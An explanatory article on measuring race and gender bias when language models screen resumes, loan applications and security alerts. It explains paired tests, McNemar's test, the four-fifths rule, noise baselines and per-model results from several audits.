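# Societal bias in language-model judgements of resumes, loan applications and security alerts

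## How language models are used to judge applicants and alerts

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT is the best-known example. A model that drafts emails can also process a job application and recommend whether to call the applicant, and some organisations now use models for such work. Societal bias here means that a model's judgement of a person changes with race, gender, religion or origin even though the qualifications, finances or danger are the same. This can happen even when the record doesn't name a group, and when the model's written reasons don't mention one.

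Three invented records show what such work looks like.

Latoya Booker applies to be a claims assistant at an insurer in Columbus, Ohio. Her resume shows an associate degree, two years in a call centre, a five-month gap, and her current job as a pharmacy cashier.

A loan file identifies its applicant only by a number. The applicant earns $58,000 a year, wants to borrow $14,000 to pay off credit cards, and made one late payment last year. The file also includes an address and bank statements, which show a monthly transfer to a relative abroad.

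The third record is a security alert, a report of possible danger that needs a priority or a response. This one comes from software that monitors a company's network, though alerts can also come from a camera or an emergency caller. At 2:14 a.m., a contractor's account, "m.hosseini", copied 1,900 files to a laptop the company had no record of.

An organisation can ask a model to do three things with each of them.

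| Record | Decide | Score or rank | Summarise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume | Phone interview, yes or no | Fit from 1 to 10, or a place among 300 applicants | Three lines for the hiring manager |
| Loan file | Approve, refuse, or refer to a loan officer | Risk of default, or a proposed interest rate | A note for the person who signs off |
| Security alert | Close it, or lock the account | Priority from 1 to 5 | An account of the night for the analyst on shift |

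Bias is easiest to see when a model makes a yes-or-no decision, because the answer either changes or stays the same. When a model gives a score, a drop from 8 to 7 may make no difference to the applicant, or it may put her just below the cutoff. When a model writes a summary, a person still decides, but the summary determines which facts that person reads first and in what tone.

A demographic cue is something in a record that signals a person's group, such as "Latoya", "hosseini", a pronoun or a stated race. The loan file has no name, but it contains proxies, which are details that correlate with a protected attribute without being one themselves. The neighbourhood may correlate with race, and the transfers abroad with national origin. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) lists locations and word choice among the signals from which a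 model can infer identity. It also mentions a recruiting tool at Amazon that marked down graduates of all-women's colleges.

### From prompt to judgement

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used a very simple prompt. The opening instruction casts the model as a hiring manager screening an application and requires a one-word answer, yes or no. The prompt then gives the firm, job title, location and posting date, followed by the candidate's profile as a block of labelled fields. The last line repeats the instruction to answer in one word.

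Software cuts all of this into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model runs those numbers through many layers of arithmetic, in which each token's numbers pick up information from the tokens before it. The result is a score $z$ for every token in the model's vocabulary, as a candidate for the next piece of text. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

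$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Here $w$ is one candidate token and the sum runs over all of them.

In a made-up example, a model judging Latoya Booker's resume gives "yes" a score of 1.7 and "no" a score of 1.8, and every other token is negligible. The probability of "yes" is then about 47 percent. Gao and colleagues set the models to write the most likely token every time, so under that setting the model's answer is no. If a different name on the same resume raises the score for "yes" by 0.3, the probability rises to 55 percent and the answer becomes yes. For a much stronger candidate, with "yes" at 3.7 and "no" at 1.0, the same increase moves the probability from 94 to 95 percent and the answer is still yes. A small, constant effect of a name therefore shows up in yes-or-no answers only among borderline candidates, which matters when interpreting paired tests, the experiments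 that change one cue and compare the two answers.

A rating works the same way, with "7" and "8" in place of "yes" and "no". To write a summary, the model picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next one. Choosing "solid" instead of "impressive" in the first line therefore changes the probabilities of all the words that follow.

Many current models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model predicts its answer from text that includes this reasoning, so the reasoning can change the answer. However, it is not a record of the model's computation and may leave out factors that affected the answer. Gao and colleagues switched it off in the reasoning models they tested, so their results describe judgements made without it.

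Ranking can take another route, in which the model writes nothing at all. Wilson and Caliskan fed 554 resumes and 571 job descriptions to three language models that turn a whole document into one long list of numbers, a vector. They measured how closely each resume's vector pointed in the same direction as the job's:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{r \cdot j}{\lVert r \rVert \, \lVert j \rVert}$$

with $r$ for the resume and $j$ for the job description. The closest tenth made the shortlist. To test for bias they put a name at the top of the resume. The name is part of the document, so it moves the vector, and with it the resume's place in the list.

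A language model can judge Black applicants or Iranian contractors differently without anyone writing a rule about them. A traditional credit scorecard has a fixed list of inputs, so an auditor can check that race is not on it. A language model has no such list, and it processes the tokens of a name in the same arithmetic as the degree and the gap in employment. Nothing in the design marks some tokens as relevant and others as off limits.

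How much a name affects a model's judgement depends on training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. If certain names appear more often near certain jobs, neighbourhoods or crimes, the model can learn that association because it helps prediction. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. This can weaken the association, leave it unchanged, or push the model's judgements in the opposite direction. A model can therefore become biased without anyone intending it, and nobody can rule out such bias by inspecting the code.

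### Where such systems are in use

Wilson and Caliskan cite estimates that up to 98.4 percent of Fortune 500 companies use AI somewhere in hiring. For other companies they give a figure of 51 percent, which was expected to reach 68 percent by the end of 2025. These estimates cover all kinds of AI, not just language models, and don't measure how many applicants a model turned down before a person saw the application. Outsiders can seldom find out, because the commercial systems are proprietary and independent researchers rarely get access. Wilson and Caliskan therefore tested openly available models as an approximation of what vendors sell.

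The evidence is better on how security teams use the models, though not on how many do. A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's network and sorts its alerts, often thousands a day and many of them false. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 posts written between December 2022 and September 2025 on three Reddit cybersecurity forums. Posters most often discussed using the models to respond to incidents and sort alerts. But when they described tools they had actually adopted, the discussion shifted to lower-risk jobs that an analyst can easily check, such as writing scripts and reports. Posters mentioned general-purpose products like ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot far more often than products made for security work.

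Vendors already sell systems that they market as autonomous, but the posters mostly described a model that supports an analyst's decision. They less often described a model inside a sorting process with a person in the loop, and rarely one with full control from alert to response. These forum posts are weak evidence of how common each use is, because nobody verified the posters' jobs and Reddit users tend to be keener on new technology than their colleagues. The posts also stop in September 2025, so they may be out of date.

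A model decides if its answer automatically locks the contractor's account, and advises if an analyst reads "priority 2, probable data theft by contractor" and then checks the log. The distinction is less clear in practice, because the protection the analyst adds depends on how carefully they check. Wilson and Caliskan warn of automation bias, the tendency to treat a machine's output as objective and to trust it over conflicting human judgement. A reviewer may also share the model's bias instead of correcting it.

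Ranking is hard to classify because it can both inform a recruiter's decisions and replace them. If a recruiter reads only the top tenth of a list, the recruiter decides about those applicants, but the ranking has in effect rejected the rest, even if the vendor doesn't call that a decision.

### What human employers do

A model's bias needs to be compared with people's bias, since the alternative to a model is usually a person. For hiring, a good comparison comes from experiments in which economists send employers fictitious applications with randomly assigned names and count who gets a reply. Because the names are assigned at random, a difference in replies beyond chance comes from the names and not from the applicants' qualifications.

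Bertrand and Mullainathan ran the classic resume experiment in 2001 and 2002 and reported it in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs. They usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker resumes, and in each pair they put a distinctively African-American name on one and a distinctively white name on the other. Of the 4,870 resumes, those with white names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time and those with African-American names 6.45 percent, a difference of about 50 percent. They estimated that a white name raised the callback rate as much as about eight extra years of experience.

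A cue such as a name can also change how much the rest of the record counts. A better resume raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent under white names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent under African-American names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

Kline, Rose and Walters began a far larger version in 2019, reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They chose 108 large companies and sampled up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each, each in a different county. Each vacancy normally received four pairs of applications, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name in each pair. Across 83,643 applications, employers contacted 25.1 percent of the white-named applicants and 23.0 percent of the Black-named applicants within 30 days. After adjusting for a few other features of the applications, the gap is 2.1 percentage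 points, about 9 percent of the Black contact rate.

That gap is smaller than in 2004, and much smaller in proportion because these employers replied to far more applicants. Very large firms may also discriminate less than others. Kline and colleagues cite a review of recent American experiments in which white applicants typically received 36 percent more callbacks.

The gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, nearly as large as the average gap, and the fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for 46 percent of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was almost exactly zero, yet some companies favoured men and others women. The average across a set of language models could likewise be zero even if individual models were biased in opposite directions.

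This baseline may not be purely human either. The applications went in through online portals, and 83 of the 108 companies used an outside provider's hiring platform. Some of these platforms advertise automated screening. Kline and colleagues conclude that the platforms explain only 0.1 percent of the difference between companies, but the standard deviations they report (0.6 points between platforms, 1.85 between companies) imply about 10 percent, which is a minor share but not a negligible one.

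Both experiments stop at the first contact, well before a job offer. They cover only hiring, so they provide no human baseline for loans or security alerts.

Gao and colleagues give the second gap as 1.6 points, not 2.1, and describe 1.6 as the gap that remains when applicants are compared only within the same employer and occupation. The original article contains no such estimate. It would be surprising, because each vacancy received nearly equal numbers of Black and white names, so comparing within employers and occupations should barely change the average. The averages that the article does report range from 1.9 points, with most companies weighted equally, to 2.2, for the 72 companies that received applications in all five rounds of the experiment, with 2.1 for the full sample.

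Several other numbers in the article are close to 1.6. One is the gap for a single reference group, applicants with men's names who are under 40 and list no degree, club or pronouns. Another, in the appendix, is 1.64 points, the mean of a modelled distribution across companies. A third measures how much the gap varies between companies, not its average. The later figure may come from one of these, but this is a guess. The human figure to compare models with is 2.1.

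Gao and colleagues measured a gap of 2.12 points in favour of white names in GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and reported that it exceeded the gap among human employers. After the half-point correction to the human figure, the two gaps are practically equal.

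## What counts as bias and how paired tests measure it

The 2.12-point gap for GPT-3.5-turbo measures only how much a name changes a decision. An auditor could instead compare how often a system accepts real applicants from each group, or how often it wrongly rejects them. A system that passes one of these tests may fail another.

### Eight applicants and three models

Suppose four women (Ana, Bea, Cora and Dora) and four men (Evan, Finn, Glen and Hugh) apply for a job. Three invented models judge each resume twice, once under a woman's name and once under a man's, with nothing else changed. Each table cell lists the answer under the woman's name first. "Suited" means the person would do the job well. An employer can't know this in advance, but it is known here because the example is invented.

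| Applicant | Suited | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| Bea | yes | no / no | yes / yes | yes / no |
| Cora | no | no / no | no / yes | no / no |
| Dora | no | no / no | no / no | no / no |
| Evan | yes | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| Finn | yes | yes / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| Glen | no | no / no | no / no | no / no |
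| Hugh | no | no / no | no / no | no / no |

Names don't affect Model A's decisions, but it rejects anyone with a career break, including Bea. Model B scores every resume a little higher under a man's name. Model C doesn't consistently favor men's or women's names, but changing the name on a borderline resume can change its decision in either direction.

In practice, each model would receive only the applicant's own name, so its actual decision would be the first answer for the women and the second for the men.

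| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision gap between the two names | 0 | 25 points, for men's names | 0 |
| Pairs whose answer flips | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Real selection rate, women and men | 25% and 50% | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| Suited applicants rejected, women and men | 1 of 2 and 0 of 2 | none | none |

The decision gap in the top row is an average causal effect of the cue. Let $Y_i(m)$ be 1 if the model says yes to resume $i$ under a man's name and 0 if it says no, and define $Y_i(f)$ in the same way for a woman's name. With $n$ resumes,

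$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Y_i(m) - Y_i(f)\right]$$

Model B accepts five of the eight resumes under men's names and three of the eight under women's, a gap of 25 percentage points. A consistent advantage for one group is called directional bias. Model C has a gap of zero because Bea gains from a woman's name and Finn gains from a man's. This is called instability, meaning that the model's answers change with the cue but favour neither group on average.

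Selection rates measure how often the model accepts real applicants, without swapping their names. Calculating error rates also requires knowing which applicants were suited. Rejecting a suited applicant is a false negative, and accepting an unsuited one is a false positive. Groups can differ in the rate of either error.

Model A gets a perfect score on the paired test, yet it accepts half as many women as men and rejects one of the two women suited to the job. Model B's real decisions are all correct because its preference for men's names happened not to change any of them, but it would have rejected Finn's resume under a woman's name.

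A model can also have equal error rates for two groups but different selection rates. If three of four women and one of four men were suited, a model that made no mistakes would accept 75 percent of the women and 25 percent of the men. It could accept both groups at the same rate only by making mistakes.

The causal measure has a more ambitious relative, counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues defined in 2017. As *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) explains, it compares predictions for the same individual under different values of a protected attribute. In symbols, for any outcome $o$,

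$$P(\hat{Y}_{a} = o \mid A = a, Z = z) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = o \mid A = a, Z = z)$$

Here $A$ is the protected attribute, $Z$ is everything else on record, and $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is the prediction the person would have received had the attribute been $a'$. Taken literally, the definition also covers ways the attribute could have changed the rest of the record. If Bea had been a man, she might never have taken the career break, so Model A could violate the definition even though it ignores names. A paired test is narrower because it changes only the wording of the cue and keeps the break, but an auditor can run it. For written output such as summaries, *Aligning Language Models* sets the standard as similar behaviour on the task instead of identical text.

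In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues compared selection rates and ran a paired test on the same applications. These came from 801 candidates for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, and each included a resume and the transcript of a video interview. GPT-3.5 gave every applicant a hiring rating from 1 to 5. When only a 5 counted as selection, Black and Hispanic applicants were selected at higher rates than white applicants, and women at higher rates than men. When a 4 was enough, white applicants were selected at higher rates, and the rates for men and women were nearly equal. At a cutoff of 3, selection rates hardly differed between groups.

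All these estimates were imprecise. Even exact estimates could not have shown whether the model was biased or some groups in the pool were better qualified. Gaebler and colleagues therefore made eight versions of each file, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and other signs of identity. The eight models they tested rated the women's versions moderately higher than the men's, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than white ones. Differences in qualifications could not have caused these gaps, because every group had the same files.

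### When a shift is unjust

Some researchers define bias without reference to justice. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) used significance tests to compare models' answers about resumes that differed only in gender. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if gender had no effect. Their bias score is one minus the p-value, averaged over pairs of genders.

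This score measures confidence that a difference exists and is a poor guide to its size. Gerszberg and colleagues ran about 180,000 queries per model, enough for a trivial difference to score close to 1. A model with no gender effect would also score about one half on average, rather than zero, because in a standard test on independent samples its p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The decision gap is easier to interpret because it is in units that matter to applicants.

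Even a large gap doesn't necessarily mean the model is doing something wrong. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about medicine, where a model should sometimes take a patient's sex into account. Race and gender are seldom relevant to hiring, lending or security decisions, so a shift caused by a name alone is hard to defend in those decisions.

People can still disagree about which cases count as bias. Some might welcome a model that favours Black applicants as a counterweight to employers who don't, but Gao and colleagues hold that a systematic preference in either direction violates equal treatment. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, reports that researchers on a later version of the Texas study also caution against treating such a reversal as a fix. Model A's rejection of Bea raises the separate question of whether a career break is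 any indication of how well she would work.

A model can also be biased for a group in one decision and against it in another, so a single label such as "biased towards women" can be wrong for some of its answers. Most of the models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested were more likely to hire women than men with the same resume, but recommended lower pay for the women. Across all industries, the pay difference was under three cents on the dollar.

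### The paired test with real counts

Gao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the name. Both versions got the same decision in 22,628 pairs and different decisions in the other 1,396, which are called discordant pairs.

| | Black-named version: yes | Black-named version: no |
|---|---|---|
| White-named version: yes | same answer | 953 |
| White-named version: no | 443 | same answer |

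Let $a$ be the number of pairs in which both versions got a yes. The acceptance rate for white names is then $(a + 953)/24{,}024$, and for Black names it is $(a + 443)/24{,}024$. When one is subtracted from the other, $a$ drops out:

$$\frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} = \frac{510}{24{,}024} = 2.12\%$$

So the gap depends only on the discordant pairs. McNemar's test uses them to check whether chance could have produced it. If the model had no preference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either name. In 1,396 tosses one expects 698 heads, with a standard deviation of about 19. The white-named version won 953 times, more than 13 standard deviations above that. With $b = 953$ and $c = 443$, McNemar's statistic is

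$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c} = \frac{509^2}{1{,}396} \approx 185.6$$

The 1 in the numerator is a small correction for approximating whole-number counts with a smooth curve. If the model had no preference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, so chance is very unlikely to explain a value of 185.6. The test uses only the model's answers, so it can also reveal unverbalised bias, a factor that shifts decisions without appearing in the model's written reasoning.

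If the 1,396 discordant pairs had split evenly, 698 each way, the gap would be zero and McNemar's statistic practically zero. But 5.8 percent of pairs would still flip, and in each of them an applicant's chance of a phone interview would have depended on their name.

A real model can show almost no average gap between groups and still change many individual decisions when the name changes. Gao and colleagues tested GPT-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025, and found 1,382 discordant pairs in favour of white names and 1,421 in favour of Black names. The gap is 0.16 points and not significant, yet the decision flipped in 11.7 percent of pairs, twice the share for GPT-3.5-turbo. An auditor would therefore rate GPT-oss-120b as the better of the two models on the gap alone, but as the worse on flips alone.

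Counting flips can also miss a directional bias. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, whether each of 4,472 short biographies described a professor or a nurse. They then swapped the gendered words. Making a biography female lowered the score for "professor" relative to "nurse" by about 0.5, a clear and consistent shift. But this difference in scores varied between biographies with a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20, so the model was usually far from undecided. Swapping the gender flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did. In a pool with more borderline cases, the same shift would change many more decisions.

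### The four-fifths rule

American regulators have long used a simpler measure, the ratio of a group's selection rate to that of the group with the highest rate. Federal enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure disadvantages a group (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The rule concerns real applicants, but the same ratio is easy to compute for a paired test.

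GPT-3.5-turbo approved about 91 percent of all applications, which works out at roughly 92.1 percent for white names and 89.9 percent for Black names. The ratio of the two rates is 0.98, well above the 0.8 needed to pass, even though chance cannot explain the gap. With the same rate for white names, the model would fail only if the rate for Black names fell below about 74 percent, a gap of 18 points.

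| Comparison | Higher rate | Lower rate | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers, Bertrand and Mullainathan, race | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.2 | 0.67 |
| Employers, Kline and colleagues, race | 25.1% | 23.0% | 2.1 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, race | 92.1% | 89.9% | 2.1 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, gender | 27.9% | 22.1% | 5.8 | 0.79 |

The ratio depends heavily on the share of applicants accepted. A 2.12-point gap fails the four-fifths rule if the favoured group's acceptance rate is below 10.6 percent and passes otherwise. Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model that favoured women in this test, had a ratio just below four fifths because it accepted only a quarter of applicants.

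GPT-3.5-turbo looks much more biased when we compare rejthe rates of rejection instead of acceptance. It rejected about 10.1 percent of Black-named applications and 7.9 percent of white-named ones, so a Black name raised the chance of rejection by roughly a quarter. The four-fifths rule compares only acceptance rates, and their ratio stays close to one when nearly everyone is accepted.

Under the regulation, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. Small numbers make the ratio unreliable. If an employer takes four of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from another, the ratio is 0.75, but taking one more applicant from the second group would raise it to 1. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko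 and Switzer, 2006) found in simulations that the rule often signalled adverse impact where the underlying groups did not differ.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, uses a similar ratio. According to Gaebler and colleagues, employers must publish each group's selection rate relative to that of the most selected group, but the law requires nothing further if an audit finds a disparity.

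The federal rule may soon disappear. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, planned to rescind the guidelines that contain it. The agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal went to the White House for review. Rescission would leave the statute in place, so employers would still have to justify a selection procedure that disadvantages a group, but without the federal guidance on how to do it.

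### Clustered records and repeated tests

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, and in most audits they aren't. Gao and colleagues made four pairs for each of 6,006 job postings. If a model reacts to names more strongly for receptionists than for analysts, all four pairs for a receptionist post will tend to tilt the same way. Four such pairs carry less information than four unrelated ones. For clusters of $m$ pairs whose results have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the estimated gap grows by a factor of about

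$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

At worst, with $\rho = 1$ and four pairs per posting, the variance quadruples and the margin of error doubles.

To allow for this, Gao and colleagues used a bootstrap. They drew 6,006 postings at random from their list, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap. They did this 2,000 times, and the middle 95 percent of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. The ordinary formula, which treats all 24,024 pairs as independent, gives the same interval to two decimal places, so clustering by posting made practically no difference here. Clustering could matter more in the Texas study, where eight versions came from each applicant's file, and Gaebler and colleagues adjusted their margins of error for it.

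Test cases that share a name also form a cluster. If an audit represents Black women with five names and the model happens to penalize one of them, the result may reflect that name more than the group. Resampling postings doesn't address this. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) addressed it by using at least 670 different full names per group, each on no more than 12 resumes.

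Testing many models raises the chance of a false alarm. A test at the 5 percent level flags, on average, one unbiased model in twenty. With fourteen independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{14}$, or 51 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.36 percent for fourteen models. The p-value for GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap is far below that threshold. Two other race gaps in the same study, with p-values of 0.041 for Gemini-2.5-flash and 0.019 for Grok-4.1-fast, are significant at the 5 percent level but not after the correction.

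### How much would any edit change?

A model may change its answer simply because the text changed. Yang and colleagues showed this with 919 medical exam questions about patients. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 percent of the questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1 percent when they reworded one sentence and left the gender alone. The difference between the two rates is well within chance. Without the rewording test, it would have seemed that gender altered about one answer in seven.

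A flip rate needs a noise baseline, a measure of how often answers change when nothing relevant has. The simplest way to get one is to send the same prompt repeatedly. Models that pick their words partly at random will sometimes answer differently, and a cue should at least change answers more often than repetition does.

Paired tests need a stricter baseline than the variation between repeated prompts. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues edited 100 patient descriptions in four ways: they swapped gender, removed it, added hesitant phrases or added colourful language. Two Llama models from Meta made three decisions about each patient, such as whether to recommend a visit to a clinic. Of the 24 combinations of edit, decision and model, 14 had effects larger than the variation between repeated prompts. Only 2 of those 14 also exceeded the effect of paraphrasing.

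The baseline edit also has to change about as much text as the edit under test. When Yang and colleagues reworded 5 percent of the text, the smaller Llama model changed 5 to 6 percent of its answers on two of the decisions. When they reworded 60 percent, it changed 13 to 14 percent. A paired test will therefore understate the effect of a one-word name change if the baseline is a heavy paraphrase, and overstate the effect of a thorough gender swap if the baseline is a light one.

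With matched paraphrases, only 5 of the 120 tests in that experiment were significant after correction. All five involved colourful language, and none involved gender. To check that the method could detect an effect, Yang and colleagues asked the models whether the patient was male. The gender swap changed 87 percent of the smaller model's answers and 96 percent of the larger one's.

Yang and colleagues also repeated DiscrimEval, an audit closer to hiring and lending, with 70 scenarios involving decisions about people's lives. In the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a favourable decision by 1.0, enough to turn a 50 percent chance into 73 percent. Yet none of 14 contrasts by race, gender or age could be distinguished from the effect of a paraphrase of the same length. These results don't refute the original audit, which tested a different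 model, Claude 2.0.

These null results should be interpreted cautiously because two of the datasets are small and a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning, which inflates the baseline and hides real effects. Yang and colleagues therefore conclude only that they could not distinguish the effect of changing gender or race from the effect of paraphrasing, not that gender or race had no effect.

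Noise is also a more plausible explanation for some findings than for others, because it should produce about as many flips in one direction as in the other. It could easily account for a split of 698 against 698, or for most of GPT-oss-120b's 2,803 discordant pairs, but it cannot account for 953 against 443. Swapping one white name for another would measure how many flips are due to noise, but Gao and colleagues report no such baseline. Until someone measures it, GPT-oss-120b's flips show that the model is unreliable on borderline applications but don't establish that it is reacting to race.

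### Objections to paired tests

Besides race and gender, a name hints at age, because names go in and out of fashion, and Keita and colleagues cite evidence that it also signals education, income and citizenship. A model that rejects a resume with the name Lakisha might be reacting to class. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), another audit of resume screening, therefore treats its results as responses to everything a name conveys. The models it tested correctly identified the intended gender and ethnicity of every name, but that doesn't rule out that they also inferred other traits.

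Matching names on class is difficult. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), an audit of housing recommendations, took its first names from a list that researchers had validated for perceived race but not scored for perceived class. The closest substitute is the education of the mothers who chose each name, ranked within their own race. By this measure, 11 of the 18 names on one side of the comparison were in the top quarter, compared with none of the 14 on the other.

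Names can also differ in ways unrelated to meaning. Keita and colleagues note that the number of tokens in a name can change results. If rarer names split into more tokens and one group's names are rarer, the effect of token count will look like directional bias. Paraphrasing doesn't remove this problem, because a paraphrase isn't tied to a group.

Lakisha loses the interview whether the model associates her name with race, poverty or an unusual spelling, and so do others with names like hers. The paired test correctly measures that loss but cannot identify the reason, which matters to anyone trying to fix the model. The standard remedies that Yang and colleagues list from causal inference include defining the change more narrowly and expressing the same attribute in several ways to see whether the effect persists. If names, pronouns and an explicit statement of race all move decisions in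 the same direction, class and spelling become less plausible explanations.

A paired test is also hard to interpret when one side of the pair carries no cue. Keita and colleagues gave each resume a name and a line about affiliations, then asked four models to identify the group. The models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions in at least 98.5 percent of answers, but the white versions in only 8 percent. For the white versions, they mostly answered that they couldn't tell. Comparing the Black and white versions is therefore close to comparing a stated identity with none. If the Black version scores higher, the model may favour Black applicants, or it may reward any applicant who mentions a community group.

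An audit can separate these explanations by using three versions of each record: two that cue different groups and one with no cue. A difference between the two cued versions cannot come merely from mentioning a group. The neutral version shows whether the difference comes from better treatment of one group or worse treatment of the other. Asking the model to identify the group, as Keita and colleagues did, shows whether the cues worked. Gaebler and colleagues ran the same check and found that most models identified the intended race and gender more than 90 percent of the time.

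The most serious limit of paired tests is that they make qualifications equal by design, so they cannot show whether qualifications are equal among real applicants, or whether the model relies on criteria that disadvantage a group without good reason. Model A would pass any number of paired tests and still reject women with career breaks. Removing names doesn't solve this problem either. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the Texas applications, selection rates hardly changed, and models could still infer race and gender accurately from the remaining text.

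Evaluators therefore need selection rates as well as paired tests, and error rates where they can measure them. Error rates are rarely measurable, because usually no one learns whether a rejection was correct. An employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed, a lender never sees whether a refused borrower would have repaid, and an analyst who closes an alert may never learn that the intrusion was real.

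## Names, pronouns and hiring decisions

Paired tests on resumes have produced conflicting results. In a 2024 study, models that match texts favoured white names. Most chat models since then slightly favour Black applicants and women when asked to decide yes or no on an interview. However, another audit found that models estimate higher salaries for men than for women with the same work history. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what researchers asked the models and what else they changed on the resumes.

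### White names in text-matching models

Wilson and Caliskan presented the result on white names in October 2024. They ran a chi-square test on the shortlisted resumes for each of their three text-matching models and each occupation. The test checks whether a split between groups is more uneven than expected by chance. White names did significantly better in 85.1 percent of the tests and Black names in 8.6 percent. Men's names did significantly better in 51.9 percent and women's in 11.1 percent.

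A University of Washington press release, *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024), said the tools favoured white names "85% of the time". This figure is a share of tests, not of applicants, and a test counts the same whether the shortlist is lopsided or only somewhat uneven.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) re-analyses the same data to measure the size of the disadvantage. For GritLM, one of the three models, it compares white men with Black men in shortlists of 50 by dividing the lower selection rate by the higher one. The ratio averaged 0.763. It fell below four fifths in 55 percent of the shortlists and below two thirds in 21 percent.

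Chance accounts for a good part of those numbers. The ratio is always the lower rate divided by the higher one, whichever group each belongs to, so any random imbalance pushes it below 1. If a coin toss decided each of the 50 places, the ratio would average about 0.81, and 48 percent of shortlists would have a ratio below four fifths. Wilson and Caliskan's tests still establish the direction of the bias, but the typical disadvantage in GritLM looks much smaller than "85 percent" suggests.

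Black men fared worst, and their names did not come out ahead of white men's names in any test. They came out ahead of Black women's names in only 14.8 percent of tests, while Black women's names came out ahead in 67 percent. The difference between white men and white women was the smallest. An audit that compares only men with women, or only Black with white applicants, would miss this pattern because it averages over the subgroups.

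To mirror the American population, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that appear about 5.5 times as often in a large text collection as the Black names. A model that only favoured common names would therefore appear to favour white ones.

### The reversal in yes-or-no answers

Gao and colleagues gave fourteen chat models the same yes-or-no test. It used real entry-level job postings and invented candidates, each with a school, a grade average and a list of past employers. For the gender comparison, they made a pair of Black candidates and a pair of white candidates at each step, which doubled the number of pairs from 24,024 to 48,048. They ran this comparison on thirteen of the models.

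In the table, a positive race gap favours white names and a positive gender gap favours men, both in percentage points. "n.s." marks a gap that is not significant after correction for the number of models.

| Model | Year | Approved in race test | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | −0.35 n.s. | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
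| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | 52% | −0.16 n.s. | −0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2025 | 40% | −0.37 n.s. | −0.03 n.s. |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | −0.16 n.s. | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 2025 | 58% | −0.40 n.s. | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
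| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14 n.s. | +0.11 n.s. |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 n.s. |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, a year too early.)

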